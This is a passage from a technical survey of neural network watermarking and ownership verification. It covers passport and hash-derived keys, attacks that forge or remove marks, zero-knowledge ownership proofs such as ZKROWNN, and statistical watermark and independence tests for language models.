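Another approach is to make the network work properly only with the right key. Fan and colleagues call such a key a passport. It is an array of numbers $P$ that the network combines with a layer's filter weights $W$ to compute a scale factor,

$$\gamma=\mathrm{Avg}(W*P),$$

where $*$ is the sliding multiplication that a convolutional layer performs on its input. A second array gives a shift $\beta$ in the same way, and the layer multiplies its normal output by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. The signs of the scale factors can also spell out the owner's signature. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 10% with counterfeit passports, which is no better than guessing.

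The owner can distribute the passport with the model, which adds about 10% to the computation each use requires. Alternatively, the owner can keep the passport secret and train the network to work both with and without the passport layers. The judge then needs the suspect's weights to insert those layers. A third version adds a trigger set, so the owner can first gather evidence through the public interface.

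Fan and colleagues show that forging is impossible if every wrong passport reduces performance by more than a set amount. The proof follows immediately from this condition, so the result applies to real networks only if they satisfy it.

The averaging step discards most of the passport $P$. Apart from effects at the edges, $\gamma$ depends only on the average of $P$ in each channel. In a layer with one channel whose filter weights add up to 0.5, any passport with an average of 0.4 gives $\gamma=0.2$. Anyone who receives the passport with the model can therefore make a different one that works equally well.

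An attacker may not need the same scale factors. Liu and colleagues report that in 2023 Chen and colleagues found substitute passports that preserved accuracy, because a network can perform well with different factors. The passport scheme was meant to reject wrong keys that an attacker chooses for the marked model, and this attack defeats it. The proposition does not cover unrelated models.

### Keys derived from a signature

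Li, Wenger and colleagues prevent the claimant from freely choosing the trigger. The owner signs a text containing their identity and a timestamp, and hash functions turn the signature into a small pattern of pixels, its position in the image and a target label. The pixels have values of 2,000 and −2,000, far outside the normal range of 0 to 1.

During its initial training, the network learns to classify an image containing the pattern as it would without the pattern, and to give the target label when every sign in the pattern is reversed. The judge verifies the signature, regenerates the pattern and accepts the claim if both responses occur on more than 80% of test images.

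Using both responses reduces accidental matches. An unmarked network might ignore a pattern in an unimportant corner of the image, but it would then also ignore the reversed pattern and not give the target label.

Under this design, trying to pirate a model by adding a second mark also damages the model. When the researchers tried it, normal accuracy fell to between 11% and 36% across six tasks, and the new mark still failed. In one experiment with handwritten digits, adding a second mark took about ten times as much training as building a marked model from scratch. The owner has to embed the original mark from the start, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

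The signature prevents a claimant from presenting somebody else's mark as their own, but it does not stop them from creating many signatures and keeping the one that works best. For example, a claimant could train several models, try one signature after another at about a second per check, and register the first whose pattern passes on all the models.

Protection against this search requires an extremely low false positive rate. Li, Wenger and colleagues tested 1,000 random marks on unmarked networks for each task and found no false positives, which is good evidence for the half of the rejection condition that concerns random keys. But 1,000 marks are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 0.3%, at which a claimant could find a working signature after a few hundred attempts. A registry could make the search harder by allowing only one signature per identity and date.

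### Keys derived from a hash

Kallas and Furon (2022), in *ROSE*, measure how hard such a search would be. They assume that any claimant may be a "Usurper" who stole the model first and made the key afterwards. The judge should accept only if the match is unlikely to be chance and a matching key would take too much work to forge. Their measure of the first is rarity, defined as

$$R=-\log_2\Pr[M\geq m],$$

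where $m$ is the number of matching triggers and $M$ is the number that a random key would match. A rarity of 50 bits means that a random key would do as well with probability $2^{-50}$.

Forging can be easy even when rarity is high. If a secret seed determines the labels but the claimant can choose the images, the claimant can alter each image until the model gives the required label, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of triggers. Deriving each label from a hash of its image barely helps. The claimant can make the model give some label, then change single pixels imperceptibly until the hash gives that label too. With ten classes, this takes about ten attempts per image.

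Kallas and Furon's solution is to hash all the images together and derive all the labels from the result. Changing one pixel anywhere then changes every label, so the claimant cannot fix the triggers one at a time. They put the total work at

$$W=s\,(2t\,\omega_F+2^R\omega_H),$$

where $s$ is the number of triggers, $t$ is the number of steps needed to alter an image, and $\omega_F$ and $\omega_H$ are the costs of running the model and computing a hash. The work now doubles with each additional bit of rarity. In their smallest experiment with handwritten digits, the network reproduced 33 of 40 labels. This gives a rarity of 86 bits, so a forger would need about $2^{86}$ attempts.

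Kallas and Furon analyse forgers who already have the model, but joint hashing also defeats claims made in advance. If the hash behaves like a random function, the labels are new random draws whatever images the claimant chooses. An unrelated model matches them with the binomial probability $p$, even if everyone knows how it will classify the images. A claimant who makes $q$ attempts therefore succeeds with probability at most $qp$. For $p=2^{-128}$ and $q=2^{80}$, this bound is $2^{-48}$. This satisfies both halves of the rejection condition, for keys chosen in advance and for models fixed in advance. The judge does not need to know the images' true labels, because a claimant can't make the hash produce them.

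The decision threshold has to be higher than for honest keys. With ten classes and 100 triggers, requiring 31 matches keeps the probability $p$ of accidental acceptance below $10^{-8}$, but a claimant could try $10^8$ keys on an ordinary computer. Getting $p$ below $2^{-128}$ requires 65 matches. A stolen copy that has lost half the trigger labels would usually match fewer than that, so the owner needs more triggers to tolerate the same damage.

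Kallas and Furon found that the marks lasted well, although the attacks they tested were mild. They fine-tuned at a learning rate of only 0.00001 and did not test copying the model through an interface. JPEG compression of the inputs lowered the share of recovered labels on CIFAR-10 by as much as 32 percentage points, but with 128 triggers the rarity stayed above 130 bits.

The same idea works for marks in the weights. NeuralMark, the scheme in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, requires the message to be a hash of the secret matrix, so a forger who adjusts the matrix to fit the message also changes the message. Adding this check to the bit-string scheme of Uchida and colleagues would be enough to give the $qp$ bound, because the bits read from the weights depend on the matrix but not on its hash.

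NeuralMark also uses the hash to choose which weights carry the mark. It repeats the message along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and does this four times. Two owners with different messages therefore use mostly different weights, which makes it harder for one to overwrite the other's mark. In one overwriting test, the attacker embedded a new mark at 1,000 times the owner's embedding strength. The owner's NeuralMark message remained fully readable, while the scheme of Uchida and colleagues retained only 54% of its bits, close to chance. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 reduced NeuralMark's matching bits to 92%, still above its threshold. At 0.1, only 51% matched, but the model's accuracy had fallen to 75%. The attacker's own mark was fully readable throughout, so a judge would still need dates to decide between the two claims.

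The NeuralMark paper explains that letting the claimant choose these weights separately would be unsafe, because a forger could hash a simple matrix and then pick weights whose signs match the hash. Deriving the selection from the hash prevents this but creates a gap in the paper's security proof. The proof assumes that each bit of a forged message matches the extracted bit with probability one half. That would be correct if the extracted bits did not depend on the hash, but here the hash determines which weights the verifier reads.

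A small example shows how the bound can fail. Take two weights, $(-1, 2)$, a two-bit message, one round of selection and the key $(-1, 1)$. If the key's hash is 01, the verifier keeps the weight 2, multiplies it by the key to get $(-2, 2)$, and reads 01, which matches the hash. If the hash is 10, it keeps −1, gets $(1, -1)$, and reads 10, which also matches. If the hash is 11, it averages the weights to 0.5 and reads 01, which does not match. A hash of 00 selects no weights. The key therefore passes for two of the four possible hashes, but the stated bound is one in four.

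It is unclear whether anyone can forge a 256-bit message after four rounds of selection. The experiment used ten random forgeries, which matched about 49% of the bits, and none designed to exploit the selection. Hashing the matrix but always reading the same weights would give the stronger guarantee, with less protection against overwriting.

### Recent defences

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the study of false claims from trigger sets with wrong labels to fingerprinting methods that compare two models' outputs on a set of test images. Its dishonest claimant registers images so easy that every competent model gives the same confident answer. For one such method, ModelDiff, this reduced the distance between unrelated models on a dog-breed dataset from 0.131 to 0.093. Actual copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the unrelated models now looked more like copies than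 the real ones did. For another method, Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 average for copies.

Their defence replaces the comparison between models with a fixed target, a string of 1s and −1s. The owner adjusts the test images until the protected model's outputs produce this string, and the judge checks whether the suspect's outputs do too. Easy images no longer help a dishonest claimant, because agreement between models is not enough. Shao and colleagues report that the method stopped every false claim they tried, raised no false alarms on independent models and recognised every reused model. However, the claimant must not be free to choose the target, or they could register a string that most models already produce. Deriving the string from a hash of the test images would prevent this, as it does in ROSE.

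*SWAP* (2025) considers the same fraud against soft prompts and proposes a sequential watermark as the defence. Soft prompts are small sets of learned numbers that adapt CLIP, a model linking images and text, to a new task.

Other recent tests use weaker opponents. *ComMark*, whose trigger is a particular kind of JPEG compression, tested six other image-processing operations as accidental keys. The correct trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and the others worked at most 18.99% of the time. This is useful evidence about accidental matches, but a dishonest claimant would search for images that set off the mark instead of trying standard operations.

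## How can ownership be proved without giving away the key?

A judge who runs the verifier usually sees the whole key, even if the claimant derived it from a hash or a signature. If the key leaks, thieves can train the mark out of their copies, and the owner cannot rely on it in the next dispute. Adi and colleagues observe that the bit-string scheme of Uchida and colleagues has the same weakness.

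Anyone who has the key can easily remove the mark. Li and colleagues describe two methods. For a trigger set, the thief trains the network on the triggers with shuffled labels. For a mark in the weights, the thief adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. In the marked toy layer, the weights are $(0.4, 0, 0.3)$ and the first row of the key is $(1, 1, -1)$, which gives a sum of 0.1. A thief who knows that row can flip the bit by changing the weights to $(0.35, 0, 0.36)$, which makes the sum −0.01. When Li and colleagues attacked five schemes in this way on a CIFAR-10 network, four of the attacks reduced its performance by 0.2% or less.

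The unremovability theorem of Adi and colleagues does not cover this attack, because the adversary in their game receives the verification key vk but not the marking key mk.

### Private and public verifiability

The basic scheme of Adi and colleagues is only privately verifiable, so it needs an honest judge. They call a scheme publicly verifiable if the owner and the judge can run an interactive protocol, PVerify, in which the owner's inputs are mk, vk and the suspect model $M$, and the judge's are only vk and $M$. The result must equal $\mathrm{Verify}(\mathrm{mk},\mathrm{vk},M)$ except with negligible probability, and the owner must be able to use the same vk in many proofs.

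Two proposed methods let an owner prove ownership more than once. The owner can embed several backdoors and reveal a different one each time, but the network can hold only so many without losing accuracy. The owner can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the judge that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the owner can prove ownership any number of times.

### A notary or a community

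How many people see the key depends on who judges the claim. In the centralised protocol of Li and colleagues, a single notary runs the verifier and publishes the result. The notary can also issue timestamped keys, which settle disputes between two people who have both marked the same model. But only people who trust the notary will accept the result. An attacker who compromises the notary puts every verification at risk, and one who floods it with requests can stop the service.

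In the decentralised protocol, a community of volunteers takes the notary's place. Before any dispute, the owner signs and broadcasts

$$\langle\,\text{time}\,\|\,\text{hash(key)}\,\|\,\text{hash(verify)}\,\|\,\text{hash(info)}\,\rangle,$$

where "info" describes the model's architecture and $\|$ joins the items together. A consensus protocol ensures that the members agree on the time. To make a claim, the owner broadcasts the suspect model, the key and the verifier. Each volunteer hashes the verifier to find the dated message, runs the test and submits a result, and the community votes. Volunteers earn credits that they can spend on claims of their own.

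No single corrupt member can decide the outcome, but many strangers now receive the key. Any of them could carry out the spoil attack, using the key and the verifier to alter a stolen copy until it fails the test but still performs well. Li and colleagues consider almost all existing schemes vulnerable to this attack. It cannot reverse a verdict the community has already reached, but it protects any copy that a thief releases afterwards.

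### Spending one mark per proof

As a practical solution, Li and colleagues embed many marks and reveal only one per dispute. They define a network's watermark capacity as the largest number of marks it can hold, with all of them still verifying, before its performance falls by a set amount. To measure the marks' independence, they embed $Q$ marks, spoil one at random, and report $r/Q$, where $r$ is the number that still verify.

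The experiments used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with $Q=50$. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. MTL-Sign and the bit string use marks in the weights, and the other three schemes use triggers.

| Scheme | Performance lost in a spoil attack | Capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues' bit string | 0.2% | at least 1,000 | 95.3% |
| MTL-Sign | 4.5% | at least 1,000 | 78.0% |
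| Random triggers | 0.1% | 312 | 41.0% |
| Wonder filters | 0.1% | 473 | 36.1% |
| ATGF | 0.2% | 300 | 90.4% |

The capacities are generous because Li and colleagues let the error rate rise to as much as double the clean model's, for example from 5% to 10%.

Li and colleagues say that an owner can survive as many spoil attacks as the capacity, but this holds only if the marks are fully independent. With random triggers, spoiling one mark destroys more than half of the others. If each later attack destroys the same proportion, 312 marks would shrink to one or two after six attacks. The 300 ATGF marks would last for about 56 attacks, so independence matters more than capacity here.

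*Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Li and Wang, 2022) divides a single trigger set into portions. The owner generates a chain of $N$ codes, where each code determines a trigger and its label. The last two codes come from a hash of the owner's secret, and each earlier code is a hash of the next two. The owner reveals codes from the beginning of the chain, so anyone who has the first 20 would need to invert the hash to find the 21st. In Choi and colleagues' chain, each trigger is a hash of the one before, so an owner who wanted this protection would have to reveal the last triggers first.

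If each proof shows $K$ triggers, Li and Wang conclude that the owner can withstand at least $N-K$ eavesdropping attacks, because each new proof moves one place along the chain. With $N=100$ and $K=20$, that would be 80 attacks. But 19 of the 20 triggers in the second proof also appeared in the first, and a thief may have trained them away. An owner who needs 20 fresh triggers each time can give only five proofs. The hash also doesn't protect hidden triggers from being damaged by the training that removes exposed ones.

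Digital signatures would remove the limit on the number of ownership proofs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) connects a signature checker in parallel with the network. The checker changes the network's output whenever an input carries a message with the owner's valid signature. An auditor receives signed messages but never the signing key, so the owner can sign new messages for the next audit. Because the checker is separate from the network's weights, fine-tuning does not weaken the mark, but a thief who has the model file could delete the checker. The security proofs cover only adversaries with black-box access, and the mark does not survive when a thief trains a new network on the model's outputs.

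### Computing with a hidden key

Zero-knowledge watermark detection is older than neural network watermarking. *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership* (Adelsbach and Sadeghi, 2001) defined it for images and other digital media. The judge holds the disputed work and a commitment to the watermark. If the detector also needs the key or the original work, the judge holds commitments to those too. The owner proves that they know values that open these commitments and make the detector accept.

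Their protocol commits to a value $m$ by computing $\mathrm{com}(m)=g^m h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public, $r$ is a random secret, and all calculations are modulo a large number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values.

The bit-string scheme suits this method well. Suppose the judge has the marked toy weights, multiplied by ten to make them whole numbers, $(4, 0, 3)$. The owner has committed to the entries of the secret row $(1, 1, -1)$ as $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The judge computes

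$$c_1^4\,c_2^0\,c_3^3=g^{4\cdot1+0\cdot1+3\cdot(-1)}\,h^{r'}=g^{1}h^{r'},$$

which is a commitment to the weighted sum, although the judge knows neither the row nor the sum. The owner then gives a standard zero-knowledge proof that the committed number is not negative. The judge learns that the bit is 1 and nothing more about the row.

### Proving that hidden labels are wrong

Trigger sets are harder to handle, because somebody has to look at the triggers to check that their labels are wrong. The solution of Adi and colleagues, called cut-and-choose, is to sacrifice about half of the triggers:

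1. The owner commits to $4n$ triggers and labels.
2. The judge selects a random subset, including each trigger with probability one half.
3. The owner opens the selected commitments, and the judge checks that the labels are wrong.
4. The owner marks the model with only the unopened triggers, and later proves in zero knowledge that the suspect model matches nearly all of them.

An owner who includes one correctly labelled photograph escapes detection half the time, and one who includes $n$ escapes with probability $2^{-n}$. At least half of the roughly $2n$ hidden labels are therefore almost certainly wrong. Because the other half may be correct, the verifier's tolerance effectively doubles for the wrongly labelled triggers. With 200 hidden triggers and a tolerance of 6%, the model may miss 12, and all 12 could be among only 100 wrongly labelled triggers, or 12% of them.

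Adi and colleagues replace the judge's random choice with a hash of the commitments so that anyone can check the proof. This gives a dishonest claimant unlimited attempts, because changing one random string changes the hash and selects a new subset. With $n=100$, hiding 40 correctly labelled photographs takes about $2^{40}$ attempts, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. About 220 triggers then remain hidden. An unrelated ten-class network with 94% accuracy would match about 38 of the photographs and, by chance, 18 of the other 180 triggers. The published verifier requires nearly all 220 to match, so it would reject these 56 matches. But a threshold based on chance would accept them, since requiring 52 matches out of 220 is normally enough to keep the false positive rate below $10^{-8}$. If the judge chooses the subset after seeing the commitments, the claimant gets only one attempt.

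Adi and colleagues did not implement the protocol, and left an efficient zero-knowledge proof as an open problem.

### ZKROWNN

Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built the first complete system for proving ownership of a neural network in zero knowledge. It uses a white-box mark called DeepSigns, which hides bits in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs for a given input. The suspect model and the permitted bit error rate $\theta$ are public. The trigger inputs $X$, the message $m$ and a projection matrix $A$ stay secret. The proof covers the following calculation:

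1. Run the network on the triggers as far as the marked layer.
2. Average the activations.
3. Multiply the averages by $A$, apply the sigmoid function, and read a 1 wherever the result is at least 0.5.
4. Compare these bits with $m$ and check that the error rate is within $\theta$.

The software turns every step into equations, called constraints, and the owner proves that they know secret values that satisfy them all. The proof is a single message that anyone with the public verification key can check, so the owner doesn't have to take part in each check. A one-time setup produces the keys for making and checking proofs. Whoever runs the setup must be trustworthy, because they could use its secret random values to forge proofs.

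Sheybani and colleagues tested 32-bit marks in the first hidden layer of two small networks, using a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

| | Handwritten digits, three-layer network | CIFAR-10, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 2,093,648 | 590,624 |
| Setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
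| Size of the verification key | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

Checking the proof is fast, and the owner does almost all of the work. Proving a mark in a deeper layer would take more work, because the proof would have to cover more of the network. The sigmoid step looks unnecessary. The sigmoid of a number is at least 0.5 exactly when the number is not negative, so the system could test the sign directly. In separate tests on 128 numbers, the sigmoid took 454,656 constraints and the threshold test took 8,704.

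### A valid proof with a dishonest key

Instead of giving the judge the key mk to run the verifier, the owner can give a zero-knowledge proof that mk passes. An honest owner can convince the judge if the key passes, but no claimant can do so if it fails. The proof keeps mk secret, so the owner can use the mark again. But it does not show that the claimant made the key honestly, so a verifier that accepts dishonestly made keys will still accept them when they are hidden.

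In ZKROWNN this gap is wide open. The claimant does not have to commit to the secret values in advance, so the proof establishes only that

$$\text{some } X,\ A \text{ and } m \text{ give an error rate of at most } \theta \text{ on this model.}$$

A claimant can produce a valid proof for any network by choosing any images and any matrix, seeing which bits come out, and calling those bits the message. The error rate is then zero. Sheybani and colleagues assume that the prover will not deviate from the protocol, which excludes the dishonest claimants that an ownership test has to catch.

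The statement must include dated commitments to $X$, $A$ and $m$, and the proof must open them. Adelsbach and Sadeghi included such commitments in their definition and warned that any required property of the watermark needs its own proof or a trusted party's certificate. In their ownership protocol, a registration centre generates the watermark. Alternatively, the proof could show that $m$ is a hash of $X$ and $A$. A 32-bit message would then be too short, because a claimant could expect to find a matching key after about four billion attempts.

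Some later systems fix part of the calculation in advance. *Provable Watermark Extraction* (Bagad, Domb and colleagues) publishes a commitment to the network that reads the mark, so that a prover cannot choose that network's weights to forge a proof. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) fixes the mark reader at setup for the same reason. Both systems prove that a mark is present in a model's output, not in the model itself. For model ownership, *A Public-Key and zkVM-Based Proof of Machine Learning Model Ownership* (Park, Kim and Park, 2025) combines a 128-bit DeepSigns mark with the owner's digital signature and a blockchain timestamp. The signature and timestamp establish who made the claim and when, but not how the claimant chose the key.

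Even an honest proof reveals whether the verifier accepts. A thief who could obtain verdicts on many altered copies would learn which alterations remove the mark, so an owner has reason to limit the number of proofs. Adelsbach and Sadeghi raise a similar concern about detectors that disclose their score.

### Hidden weights and larger models

ZKROWNN also requires the suspect's weights to be public, as does PVerify. If the suspect offers only an interface, the owner has to send the triggers through it, and the suspect can record them. Park and colleagues hide the weights, but the judge then needs evidence that the hidden weights belong to the suspect model. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving that a language model computed its answer correctly, ties each layer's proof to a public commitment to the model's weights. A suspect could use such a system to prove which model answered, but would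 still see the triggers.

The owner and the suspect could run the test using secure multi-party computation, in which parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. This would hide the triggers from the suspect and the weights from the owner. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, report that one such system has run image networks more than 100 layers deep. The judge would still need a commitment to the suspect's weights, because otherwise the suspect could supply a different model for the test.

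Researchers have also reduced the memory and time the proofs need. *TeleSparse* (2025) cuts the prover's memory use by 67% and the proving time by 46%, for networks that include ResNets. It alters the network slightly, losing about 1% of accuracy, so an owner would have to confirm that the mark survives. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) proves that a detector for watermarked text ran correctly, and uses a technique called folding to merge many repeated checks into one. Folding should suit trigger sets too, because the proof repeats the same network calculation for every trigger.

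Bagad and colleagues needed 5.4 minutes to prove one run of a watermark reader with nine convolutional layers. Jandali and colleagues, whose group built ZKROWNN, say only that ZKROWNN's components could "potentially" extend to large language models.

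## How are the conditions stated for language models?

A language model's answers are text, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, so a verifier can't just count matching labels. Most recent work makes the verifier a statistical test. The test may use the suspect's weights, its answers to chosen prompts, or only text the suspect has published.

Many language models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, so the owner relies on a licence. Meta, for instance, requires products that use its models to carry the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3", as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Thousands of developers may fine-tune the same base model. Two of the resulting models can share nearly all their weights even though neither developer copied the other, so a definition has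 to specify when two models count as "unrelated".

### A definition for open weights

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) define a watermark for open-source language models as a triple $(g,\xi,D)$. The private key $\xi$ is a whole number. The function $g$ takes the original weights $\theta$ and the key, and returns the marked weights $g(\theta,\xi)$. The detector $D$ takes a text and the key, and returns 1 if the text carries the mark and 0 otherwise. The mark has to be in the weights because both users and thieves can run the model with their own software.

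The main new requirement is durability: the detector must still find the mark after users have quantized, pruned, merged or fine-tuned the model. This extends the acceptance condition to copies altered by ordinary users, but not by thieves. No requirement limits how often the detector may accept text from an unrelated model, although the main experiments hold that rate at 5%. The definition also sets aside spoofing, in which an outsider produces text with the owner's mark, because anyone who has the weights can produce such text. That is reasonable if the aim is to recognise machine-written text, but a judge deciding who owns a model also needs a rejection condition.

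### Two models from one base

Suppose companies A and C both fine-tune the same public base model, and only A watermarks its version. C has never seen A's model, so the judge should reject A's claim to C's model but accept a claim by the base model's developer, whose weights C used.

Weight similarity cannot distinguish these cases. The three-token model from before has base biases $(2.0,-1.0,0.5)$. Company A adds the key $\Delta=(0.1,-0.2,0.1)$ and gets $(2.1,-1.2,0.6)$. Ordinary fine-tuning gives C the biases $(2.05,-1.02,0.46)$. The cosine similarity between A's and C's biases is 0.997, where 1 would mean that they point in exactly the same direction.

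A's key does distinguish A's model from C's. Subtracting the base and multiplying by $\Delta$ gives a score of 0.06 for A and 0.005 for C. C's training did not depend on A's key, so C's score averages zero over the keys A might have drawn. The soundness condition of Christ and colleagues therefore covers this case, however closely C's model resembles A's.

### What removal costs

Christ and colleagues also prove that their mark is hard to remove. As before, the key $\Delta$ is the noise added to the $n$ output biases, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. In the removal game, the attacker receives the marked biases and outputs a new list. The new list's distance from the original, unmarked list serves as a proxy for lost quality. The attacker wins if the detector rejects the new list and this distance is at most $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

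The proof assumes that an attacker who has seen the marked biases considers the original biases equally likely to lie in any direction from them. Formally, the attacker's beliefs about the original biases follow a normal distribution centred on the marked ones, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in each entry.

If the attacker adds a list $u$ to the marked biases, the detector's score becomes

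$$(\Delta+u)\cdot\Delta=\|\Delta\|^2+u\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is about $\varepsilon^2n$. For an attacker who does not know $\Delta$, the second term has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|u\|$. Suppose $n=50{,}000$ and the detector accepts scores of at least half of $\varepsilon^2n$. The mark has length $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, or about $224\varepsilon$. An attack of the same length changes the score by about $224\varepsilon^2$, but the attacker needs a drop of $25{,}000\varepsilon^2$, which is 112 standard deviations. For a 2% chance of success, the attacker must move the biases by about $12{,}500\varepsilon$, or 56 times the length of the mark. Somebody who knew the original could subtract half of $\Delta$, a move of only $112\varepsilon$.

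A public base model removes that uncertainty. If A marks a fine-tuned version of a base whose biases anyone can download, a thief can copy the base's biases into A's model. In the toy example, this lowers the score from 0.06 to 0. Most owners face a worse problem. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, so the owner has to add them to carry the mark. The thief then knows that the originals were all zero and can delete the new ones.

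Distance is also a poor measure of quality here. A language model turns its token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. A thief can therefore add 100 to every bias without changing any probability, so the text is as good as before. This moves the list by a distance of about 22,400. The weight detector, as printed, rejects anything more than $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2n$ from the marked list, or 6,250 when $\varepsilon=0.5$, so it no longer detects the mark. The theorem doesn't cover this attack because, under its definition, a list that far away is ruined. A judge can fix the test by subtracting the average from each list of biases before comparing them.

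The shift does not affect the text detector, which does not use the biases. The theorem for that detector covers only attackers who change the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the resulting model to find suitable changes to the biases, but they leave the proof to future work.

The experiments used OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two models from 2022 that are very small and weak by current standards. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 or more, the detector recognised at least 80% of the smaller model's texts, which were stories, essays and computer code of up to 300 tokens. This figure excludes texts with fewer than 20 distinct tokens. To test removal, the researchers added further random noise to the marked biases of OPT-6.7B. When the noise was as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of at least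 0.6. Another language model scored the quality of the texts out of 100, and gave unmarked text only about 60. At $\varepsilon=1$, noise twice as strong as the mark reduced the quality score to zero, and the detector still recognised at least half of the texts.

That noise is a blind attack, which matches the theorem's assumption. It does not test a thief who deletes the biases.

### The rejection condition as a null hypothesis

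A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement assumed to be true until the evidence contradicts it. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of evidence at least as strong as the evidence observed. When the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is at most 1% in exactly 1% of cases, and the same holds for any other level $\alpha$. A verifier that accepts when the p-value is at most $\alpha$ therefore has a false positive rate of $\alpha$.

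The text detector of Christ and colleagues fits this form. If a text has $S$ distinct tokens and does not depend on the key, the sum of their noise values is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\sqrt S$. For 100 distinct tokens and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the standard deviation is 5. In the ideal case, where the marked model chooses each word from many equally suitable ones, the noise values average $\varepsilon^2$ per token and add up to 25, which is five standard deviations above zero and gives a p-value of about $3\times10^{-7}$. Real text gives weaker evidence because many words are predictable, and the mark has little influence on those.

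Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, extend the idea to weights inside the model. The owner draws a key $\xi$ of independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds it to the weights $\theta$ of one layer. Their null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \text{the key } \xi \text{ and the text } y \text{ are independent.}$$

The text can come from anywhere, including a person, another company's model or company C. Block and colleagues avoid the narrower hypothesis that the text came from the owner's unmarked model. A test of that hypothesis could flag human writing just because people write differently from the model.

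To test a text, the owner computes its gradient $G$, a list showing how much a small increase in each original weight would raise the log-probability of the text. The test statistic measures how well the key lines up with this list:

$$\psi=\frac{\xi\cdot G}{\sigma\|G\|}.$$

Suppose the layer has two weights, $\sigma=0.1$, the key is $(0.1,0.2)$ and the gradient is $(3,4)$. The numerator is 1.1 and the denominator is $0.1\times5$, so $\psi=2.2$ and the p-value is 0.014. A marked model tends to produce texts that the key has made more likely, which raises $\psi$. For a text that doesn't depend on the key, $\psi$ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, because a list of independent normal numbers has the same distribution in every direction.

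The p-value is therefore exact if the owner drew the key from a normal distribution and neither the text nor the original weights depended on the key. The test makes no other assumption about how the text was produced. It needs the owner's original weights but only text from the suspect. In its basic form it also needs the prompt, although deleting or replacing tokens at the start made little difference in the experiments.

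A claimant who sees the text before choosing the key can easily cheat by choosing one that points along the gradient. With a million weights, such a key of ordinary length gives $\psi=1{,}000$. As with trigger sets, the remedy is a dated commitment to a key derived from a hash.

Because the p-value is an average over keys, unlucky keys are possible here too. Suppose the scores of any two news articles have a correlation of 0.5 across keys because their gradients are similar. Then about one key in 44 lines up with their common direction by at least two standard deviations. At the 5% level, such a key flags at least 37% of news articles. A judge who collects 100 answers from a suspect should therefore not treat them as 100 independent tests. Adding their gradients together and running the test once is safer and keeps the p-value exact.

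Block and colleagues watermarked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5 Mini with little effect on quality. On school mathematics problems, the watermarked Llama scored 61.1% and the original 63.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Phi was the hardest to watermark because its text is more predictable.

### Using the randomness of training

Training is random too, so an owner who never embedded a mark may still have something that works like a key. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the random initial weights as this key. Its null hypothesis is that two models are independent, which holds if their initial weights were drawn independently.

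The test relies on the order of units in a hidden layer being arbitrary. If every order is equally likely in the starting weights, and training treats all units alike, then every order is equally likely after training. The judge can shuffle one model's units 99 times and compare each shuffled copy with the other model. If the original is more similar to the other model than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 0.01. The p-value would be invalid if, for example, each unit's learning rate depended on its position.

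A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. Even ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands, so a pairing is very unlikely to match the original order perfectly by chance. Zhu and colleagues call these p-values exact too, but strictly, only the version that shuffles the units gives exact p-values. The faster version converts the rank correlation to a p-value with a t-distribution, which is an approximation.

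Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The fast tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders, and the tests did not identify them as related.

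A thief can defeat these tests by shuffling the units of the stolen model. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that compares two pairings of the same units. This test resists shuffling, and its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 independent pairs, but they did not prove that it is an exact p-value. None of their tests covers theft by model extraction, because the tests count a model trained from new random weights on the owner's outputs as independent.

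Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The owner asks the suspect model how probable it finds each example, then measures the correlation with the order in which the owner's model saw them. If the owner shuffled the data at random, a suspect that is independent of the training run has no reason to prefer the later examples. The shuffle makes the p-value exact, whatever the data contain and however the suspect trained. (In practice the researchers again use a t-distribution to avoid computing millions of shuffles.)

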